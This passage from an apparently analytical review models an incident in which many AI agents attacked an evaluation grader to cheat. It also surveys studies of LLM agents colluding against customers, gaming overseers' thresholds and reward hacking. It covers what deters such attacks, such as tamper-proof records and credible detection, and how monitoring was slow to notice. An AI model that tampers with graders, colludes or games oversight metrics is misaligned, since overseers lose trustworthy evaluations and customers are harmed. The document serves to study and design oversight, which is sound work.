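Graber derives a lever from each part of the formula. Any one of them is enough to prevent the attack in the model.

| Lever | What the overseer does | Guarantee | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Convinces agents that nobody will check their methods (π = 0) | Nobody joins, for any ψ, η, a and ε | The evaluation can't detect cheating |
| Unalterable record | Removes every way to change the record (ψ = a = 0) | Nobody joins at any belief below certainty, if there is some perceived hazard | Security engineering, such as permanent logs and minimal access rights |
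| Credible detection | Makes agents expect to get caught (high η) | Nobody joins once η reaches π(ψ + εaM)/(1 − π) | Detection has to be real, and agents have to believe in it |

The first lever defeats the purpose of an evaluation. Conversely, a more believable check gives agents a stronger reason to tamper with the evidence. Graber argues that OpenAI could not have prevented the attack by making the grader match the published description, because agents act on what they believe about the grader, and a stricter grader would have left that belief unchanged. Telling them that the grader was lenient would have worked, but that is the same as using the first lever.

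Credible detection leaves the evaluation useful, but the hazard it requires depends on the population. For selfish agents with ψ = 0.0064, an hourly hazard of 0.0064 is enough to deter an agent that is 50% sure of a check. Deterring one that is 90% sure takes a hazard of about 0.058, and deterring one that is 99% sure takes 0.63, or about a 47% chance of being caught in any one hour. An overseer could raise the perceived hazard with decoy passwords that trigger an alarm when used. The effect would wear off if agents saw others attack for days without consequences, as they could during the incident, since OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert until 19 July, about a week after activity on the board had died down.

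Graber prefers the unalterable record because it keeps the evaluation credible and works without measuring the agents. Even partial success helps, since reducing ψ from 0.0064 to 0.0001 with η at 0.001 raises the threshold for selfish agents from 0.14 to 0.91, so only those almost certain of a check would still join.

However, the model assumes that agents know how well they can alter the record, and these agents were already wrong about the grader. Wijk and colleagues found no case of agents changing the stored record of their past actions, but could not rule it out. Some agents kept trying even after concluding that the files they could reach were not the ones that counted. A record that is secure but looks vulnerable might therefore not deter agents, so the overseer may also have to convince them that it is secure.

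It is also unclear how many agents wanted to alter anything. Of the 100 that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it. Graber treats this as a search for a way to fix the record and acknowledges that doing so may overstate what the agents stood to gain. An agent might still look for information even if the record could not be altered. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

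### Comparing the model with the record

The review's published data show when each of 1,206 agents first read the board, joined the attack (if it did) and stopped running. Of these agents, 684 (57%) joined. For 32 hours from the afternoon of 9 July, about 22% of the agents on the board were attacking. On 11 July the share rose to about 92% in roughly 13 hours and stayed there until most of the agents stopped.

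Graber gave the model the agents' arrival and stopping times, then tested whether it could reproduce six features of the attack. In the basic version, all agents hold the same belief and ψ never changes. This version came close to the total number of participants and the time of the rush, but none of its 3,454 successful solutions had the long period with a stable minority. Its best solution also had 309 agents joining in a single hour, three times as many as in reality. An S-shaped curve with three adjustable numbers and no theory behind it fitted the growth in participation better, with a typical error of 4.3 percentage points against the model's 5.4.

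The basic version fails because agents that hold the same belief and see the same news cross the threshold at almost the same time. Graber therefore added six discoveries that agents posted on the board, each of which made attacking more effective, and let beliefs differ between agents. In the version shown below, the agents are selfish, so the threshold is η/(η + ψ). Here η = 0.001, and ψ doubles at each discovery. The last column follows from Graber's distribution of beliefs, in which the median agent puts the probability of a check at 37%.

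| Discoveries so far | Time of the latest (UTC) | ψ | Threshold | Agents with a stronger belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.0001 | 0.91 | 19% |
| 1 | 10 July, 09:40 | 0.0002 | 0.83 | 21% |
| 2 | 10 July, 11:55 | 0.0004 | 0.71 | 26% |
| 3 | 11 July, 04:40 | 0.0008 | 0.56 | 35% |
| 4 | 11 July, 08:20 | 0.0016 | 0.38 | 49% |
| 5 | 11 July, 11:10 | 0.0032 | 0.24 | 67% |
| 6 | 11 July, 16:00 | 0.0064 | 0.14 | 85% |

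About a fifth of the agents are convinced enough to join from the start, and they make up the stable minority. Each discovery then lowers the threshold and draws in agents that are less convinced, which spreads the rush over several hours. The agents least convinced of a check never join. (Agents in the model also expect further discoveries, so they don't all join at the moment the threshold passes their belief.)

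| Feature | Record | Basic model | Different beliefs and public discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that ever joined | 57% | 54% | 58% |
| Share attacking during the 32 hours | 22% | No stable period | 21% |
| Time when half were attacking, 11 July | 09:30 | 09:30 | 11:30 |
| Share attacking after the rush | 92% | 71% | 83% |
| Most agents joining in one hour | 100 | 309 | 117 |
| Running time left on arrival, median for attackers relative to others | 3.9 times | 1.3 times | 2.9 times |

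The new version meets Graber's criteria for five of the six features. It narrowly misses the sixth, which required the share attacking after the rush to be at least 85%. Its typical error for the growth in participation is about 2.1 percentage points, half that of the S-shaped curve.

In this version the agents don't interact, so no agent's gain depends on how many others are attacking. The rush happens because agents with different beliefs respond to the same news. It would look just like a bank run from outside, but the remedy is different. In a bank run, calming half the depositors gives the rest less reason to withdraw. Stopping half of these attackers would leave the rest just as willing to attack, unless it also prevented the next discovery.

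### Where the discoveries came from

The fitted version takes the times of the discoveries from the record. Graber also tried to make the model produce them by giving every attacker the same chance of finding something. This failed because nobody searches before the attack begins, so discoveries can't start it, and once it has begun, agents that expect a discovery prefer to wait for others to make it. In one set of solutions, the attackers' abilities reached the halfway point of their growth a median of 20 hours after the rush they were supposed to cause. When Graber included a minority of attackers from the start to do the searching, the model could match both the stable period and the time of the rush, but then 72% to 78% of the agents joined.

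In these failed versions, the prospect of discoveries doesn't make an attack easier to start, but it can keep one going even when the agents' beliefs are too weak to have started it. In a simulation with an invented population, the same settings led to no attack if no agents were attacking at first, and to an attack by 70% of the agents if all of them were. An overseer that wants to change the agents' beliefs should therefore do so before an attack begins, because a change that would prevent an attack may be too small to stop one.

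In the real incident, the discoveries came from a few agents. Wijk and colleagues traced two of the most important discoveries to the same agent. Another agent sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it. Graber estimates that about a dozen agents made the discoveries and directed others, around a hundred reproduced and packaged the results, and roughly 700 used them. The dozen are major players in the sense of the previous section, and the model covers only the 700. The model could help an overseer estimate how a crowd will respond once a discovery is public, but not predict when the next discovery will come.

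It is harder to tell how much the attack depended on its leaders. The eleven most important coordinators all stopped early on 12 July, just as the attack began to fade, and Graber takes this as evidence of their role. But about 370 agents stopped within the same 45 minutes, probably because some outside process shut them down, so the attack might have faded even if its leaders had continued. A better test would be whether agents that received assignments joined sooner than similar agents that didn't, but the published data don't record who received one.

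### Beliefs that nobody measured

Graber fitted the model to a single incident whose outcome was already known, and added mechanisms as earlier versions failed. The match on timing is weak evidence, because the discovery times largely determine when the rush happens. The last row of the comparison is more impressive, because the model correctly gave attackers much more time than the others even though Graber never adjusted it to match the attackers' running times.

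The weakest part of the model is the spread of beliefs, which Graber chose to fit the attack and did not observe. Another version, in which agents know the discovery times in advance, fits about as well with a median belief of 8% instead of 37%, so the fit is very weak evidence of what the agents thought. Even the stable minority depends on Graber's choice of a bell-shaped distribution for the logarithm of belief. That distribution would make about 16% of the agents more than 100% sure of a check, so the model lowers their beliefs to 99.9%, and they make up most of the 19% that join at the start.

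Other differences between agents could also explain parts of the curve. Graber obtained a stable minority by giving a fifth of the agents more concern for the others, but that version matched the rest of the record poorly. A version in which agents share one belief but learn of discoveries after different delays also met five of the six criteria. It missed the stable minority, and its typical error was much larger, at about 6 percentage points. The evidence therefore supports a general account, in which agents differ and public news draws in more and more of them, better than the specific formula for π**. If the agents differed mainly in their willingness to break rules, for example, the curve might look much the same, but a secure record might not have kept them out.

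The record also has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, and they left much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught some errors and expect that others remain. OpenAI decided which questions and dates they could cover. Small timing errors would hardly affect curves measured in hours, but mistakes about the agents' motives would matter more, because the mean-field model's central assumption depends on those motives.

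Researchers could test this assumption directly by reading the agents' reasoning in the transcripts. It might show whether about a fifth of the agents were nearly certain of a check and about a sixth hardly believed in one, as the fitted version requires. Wijk and colleagues had access to about 1,300 transcripts, but only the timeline is public for each agent. Rerunning the models would be a stronger test. METR wants independent investigators to be able to rerun models after an incident, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The reviewers could not query the model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. With access to it, they could place one agent at a time in a sealed copy of the situation and vary what it reads about the check, the record and the chance of detection. Counting how often agents try to join would show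 whether there is a threshold and which of these three factors moves it.

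## Agents that communicate, collude or respond to being steered

Graber's model assumes that agents want a high score. Payment schemes assume that they want money, although an AI agent has nothing to spend it on. Paying an agent can only mean charging or rewarding the firm that runs it, rewarding the model during training, or mentioning a sum in its prompt. Evidence about one of these is a poor guide to the others.

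### What a payment means to an AI agent

A charge on the firm can work even if the agent itself wants nothing. The closest evidence comes from a year-long trial in which devices in more than a hundred homes bid for electricity on their owners' behalf. Households on the real-time price cut their bills by 27% and their peak demand by 15% to 17%, according to Knowledge Problem, a blog by an economist who helps develop such markets. Unlike a thermostat, which does what its owner sets it to do, an AI agent may not follow its firm's instruction to avoid a fee.

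Training rewards change the model itself. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) cites two experiments. Qiu and colleagues trained a model to deceive, which made it less accurate. They then ranked its answers by how well they helped predict other models' answers, and training the model on this ranking recovered most of the lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues had a second model criticise the first before a judge model set the reward, which reduced reward hacking (collecting the reward without doing the task as intended). Only developers can set training rewards, so a marketplace that hosts other firms' agents can't use this method.

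Promising agents rewards in a prompt has mixed effects. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) offered 23 models money for correct answers on eight tasks, such as adding numbers and solving sudokus, and found no detectable change in accuracy. But when Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) paid agents for sharing information in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, some changed their behaviour dramatically. Ten copies of a model each had tasks that required information held by the others. Sharing cost nothing, and the prompt told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. The researchers then added either a bonus for each piece of information shared, worth 10% of a task's value, or explicit instructions to request information, send it and submit tasks without delay.

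| Model | Tasks completed, as a share of the maximum | Change with the bonus | Change with explicit instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | +191% | +83% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | +75% | +99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | +47% | +78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | −5% | +6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | +1% | +2% |

Without the bonus, o3 often withheld information to bargain with. It reached 95% of the maximum when software answered all its requests automatically, so it was able to do the work.

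The two studies are compatible if a promised payment affects what a model chooses to do but not how well it can do it. A third study, *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), fits this pattern. GPT-5.6 Luna labelled people's occupations in texts and could abstain. When it was offered money for answers, the share of labels that the text didn't support rose from 17.0% to 29.3%.

It is less clear whether the models respond to the money or take it as a hint about what the user wants. GPT-5 mini improved more with plain instructions than with the bonus. If the bonus is only a hint, doubling it may do nothing, whereas the payment rules in mean-field models depend on larger payments having larger effects. Models do seem to respond to the amounts when the prompt makes profit their goal. The sellers in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* came within 5% of the theoretical monopoly and competitive prices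 in simple tests. An overseer should therefore test several payment sizes on each model, with the instructions its owner uses.

### Collusion and enforced rules

Agents that share an overseer's private recommendations with each other can undo the effect of those recommendations, as the two-service example showed. Agents can also collude against their customers, possibly without exchanging messages.

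In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), two firms run by AI agents repeatedly chose how much to produce of two goods, whose prices fell as output rose. The firms couldn't talk, but each saw the last 30 rounds and kept notes. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that, in this market, each firm took over the good it could make more cheaply.

The researchers compared a market without rules, one where the prompt banned collusion, and one with public rules that a program enforced. The program checked for signs of collusion, such as high market concentration. After a warning, it fined firms 35%, 75% and eventually 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend them. Firms that returned to competing could earn credits against their fines. Each condition had 90 runs, split between three models and three mixed pairs.

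| | No rules | Ban in the prompt | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Announcing the penalties was rarely enough to deter collusion. The program issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state that deterrence requires the chance of a penalty times its size to be at least the gain from colluding. If collusion earns a firm an extra 100 a round and the program penalizes it a quarter of the time, the penalty must be at least 400.

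The ban in the prompt was unreliable. It lowered the average score of Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised that of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, by contrast, GPT-5 Mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. In that experiment, however, the firms set prices instead of quantities, and the instructions were worded differently.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo and colleagues) mainly tests whether differences between sellers weaken collusion. The sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1 and saw their own sales and profits but not the demand formula. The prompt set each seller's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit.

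| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient, one simple learning algorithm that keeps adapting | 8% |
| One patient with a larger model, one patient with a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Standard theory explains why collusion eventually fails as sellers are added. Suppose n sellers share a profit of 1 each round. A seller that undercuts the rest takes the whole 1 once, and competition then drives everyone's profit to zero. If each seller values the next round at a fraction δ of the present one, colluding pays only if δ is at least 1 − 1/n. That is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.8 for five and 0.9999 for 10,000. (Three sellers colluding more strongly than two doesn't fit this simple account.)

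Large populations of separate sellers should therefore find this kind of collusion very hard. But if five firms own all 10,000 agents, the effective number of sellers is closer to five. Using different models may not do much to prevent collusion. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, the larger model led and the smaller one followed, and in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' study, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of identical ones.

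### When agents expect the policy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas warned that a relationship measured under one policy may not hold under another, because people's behaviour depends on which policy they expect. This warning, known as the Lucas critique, applies to the on-off test an overseer might use to measure how a population responds to an incentive.

Suppose agents send a service 10,000 requests a day, and the overseer charges for requests on half of all days, chosen at random. On a charged day, agents drop 500 requests and postpone another 2,000 until the next free day. The service then handles 7,500 requests on a charged day and an average of 12,000 on a free day, so the charge appears to cut requests by 4,500 a day. If the overseer makes the charge permanent, agents no longer save anything by waiting, and requests fall by only 500 a day. A safer test would keep the charge in place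 for weeks, so that agents had little to gain by waiting.

A mean-field game partly answers the critique because it recomputes the agents' best behaviour under each new policy, but this requires knowing their goals. The response curves measured for language models describe what agents do but not why, so they are more likely than goals to change once agents know about the steering. For instance, agents might stop following the majority if they learned that somebody had planted part of it.

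Agents can also game whatever the overseer measures. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' program gave firms relief from fines only if a concentration index, the sum of the squared market shares, was at most 0.65. Two firms could meet that limit with one selling 77% of a good and the other 23%. The researchers acknowledge that agents may learn to game such thresholds.

The collusion score has the same weakness, because it uses the same measures of concentration and specialisation that the program penalised. Two firms that split production of both goods equally but made too little of each would keep prices high and still score 0, although one of the program's detectors checks for suspiciously similar output. The lower profits under enforcement aren't conclusive evidence of less collusion, since they are partly due to the fines. The prices customers paid would be a better test.

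### When the number of agents is a choice

Mean-field models usually take the number of agents as given, but an owner can copy an AI agent almost for free. Any payment per agent therefore gives owners a reason to create duplicates, which security researchers call a Sybil attack.

If half of 10,000 agents use the fast service, the charge of 1/2 raises 2,500 a round, and an equal refund gives each agent 0.25. If an idle copy costs 0.01 a round to run, an owner with one agent can register 99 idle copies for about 1 a round and collect refunds of almost 25. If other owners do the same, copying pays until there are 250,000 accounts and the refund falls to 0.01. The 240,000 idle copies then cost 2,400 a round, nearly all the revenue. Each original agent bears a cost of 0.99, compared with 0.75 if nobody registered copies, so the charge loses almost all its benefit.

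Because of the copies, an overseer that treats each account as a separate agent would also badly misjudge the population distribution. Half of the original agents still use the fast service, but they make up only 2% of all accounts.

Spreading the same requests over more accounts doesn't reduce the total charge. The overseer could protect the refund by dividing it among verified owners. It could also base each refund on verified work, but only if copies couldn't invent useless work to claim more.

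### How far incentives can go

Bergemann and colleagues ask what a designer can achieve without knowing agents' aims or abilities. An agent can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. In one of their examples, if more capable agents have aims closer to the designer's, the designer can do as well as if it knew each agent's aims and abilities. If more capable agents have aims further from the designer's, tests don't help, and the designer can do no better than give every agent the same permissions.

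With several agents, the designer can use each one's report to check the others'. Suppose two agents both see a "high" signal half the time, and otherwise one of them, chosen at random, sees "low". The designer wants them to act only when both signals are high, but the agents always want to act, so an agent that sees "low" has a reason to lie.

An agent that sees "high" should think there is a two-thirds chance that the other agent also saw "high", while one that sees "low" should be certain that the other saw "high". The designer scores each report by how well the corresponding belief predicts the other agent's report. The score is 2p minus the sum of the squared probabilities in the belief, where p is the probability the belief gives to what the other agent reports. An agent that sees "low" expects a score of 1 if it is honest and 7/9 if it lies. One that sees "high" expects 5/9 if it is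 honest and 1/3 if it lies. A further payment cancels the agents' incentive to act, and an unlimited penalty deters disobedience.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that such scores can make agents follow any rule they are able to follow. The proof assumes that the designer knows what each type of agent believes about the others, and that these beliefs differ between types. It also assumes that rewards are free and unlimited, which is plausible when they are numbers in a training run but not when a regulator pays them from a budget.

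A side agreement between agents can defeat the scheme. In the example, honest agents get 2/3 each on average, but two agents that always report "high" get 7/9 each, and the designer gets the right actions only half the time. Each agent could do even better by breaking the agreement and reporting "low", so the pair would need a way to enforce it unless they were copies that reliably make the same choice.

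Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that incentives leave a gap that only prosocial agents, which value others' welfare as well as their own, can fill. They start from the premise that no contract can cover everything. For example, if two firms' agents agree to build software together, a contract can punish an agent that contributes nothing but not one that makes little effort, because nobody can observe effort.

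Huang and colleagues prove that some welfare is always lost if, in some situations, no available rule makes the best outcome an equilibrium for selfish agents. This follows almost directly from the premise. They acknowledge that the premise fails if contracts are complete or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome, so their theorem doesn't contradict Bergemann and colleagues' result.

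The size of the gap in practice is harder to determine. Huang and colleagues tested five models in a prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort. The table shows the models' average scores for reaching the best joint outcome.

| Instruction to the agents | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| No such instruction | 9% | 89% | 87% |
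| Maximise the group's total | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

Under enforced contracts, the selfish agents contributed about 82% of the time but often made little effort, which is another case of agents gaming what the overseer can measure. The prosocial agents' near-perfect scores aren't surprising, because the researchers had prompted them to maximise the total being measured. The middle row, for agents given neither instruction, matters more for policy. These agents came close to the best outcome once they had an agreement, even an unenforced one, so with contracts, ordinary agents may fall short of the best outcome by much less than agents told to be selfish.

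*CoopEval* (2026) also supports the case for incentives. It shows that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each sustain any outcome that all the players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. But sellers all prefer a cartel to competition, so the same tools could help agents collude against their customers.

Prosocial agents have a similar problem, because they may help only their own group. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to help the other agents. Huang and colleagues add that a single selfish agent can make a prosocial group collapse, and they cite work by Caragiannis and colleagues in which altruism worsened outcomes in some congestion games. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* objects that prosocial prompts and training help only when model providers and users choose to adopt them. An overseer can't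 count on everyone adopting them in a market open to any firm.

### Proposals for agent markets

Several proposals combine incentives with ways to trace what agents do. According to a summary by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) call for markets with permanent cryptographic identities, records that nobody can alter, and contracts written as code. Hammond and colleagues (2025) divide multi-agent failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

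That division matters because fixing one failure can make another worse. A public record of every transaction would help agents coordinate and help an overseer find violations, but it would also let sellers see who was undercutting them. That could help sellers collude, since unequal access to market data weakened collusion in Keppo and colleagues' experiment. A record of prices that only the overseer can read would avoid this problem.

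Cryptographic identities alone would be a weak defence against duplicates. They can prove that the same account acted twice, but not that two accounts have different owners, since anyone can create more keys. The overseer would have to tie each identity to a person or firm.

Contracts written as code also depend on agents agreeing on good terms. When Huang and colleagues' agents shared a fishing ground, they often set catch limits far below what the stock could sustain. They renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which a contract was provably inefficient. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that agents also did poorly when the parties' positions were unequal.

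Knowledge Problem argues that Bergemann and colleagues' approach needs feedback, because their designer sets the rules once. In an electricity market where devices bid, the price rises whenever demand gets too high, and an operator can revise the market's rules if they stop working. A reader commenting on the post objects that a market that updates every five minutes is too slow when agents can combine their tools to leak data almost instantly. Prices work for congestion because it eases once agents cut back, but a later price can't recover leaked data, so the overseer would have to block leaks before they happen.
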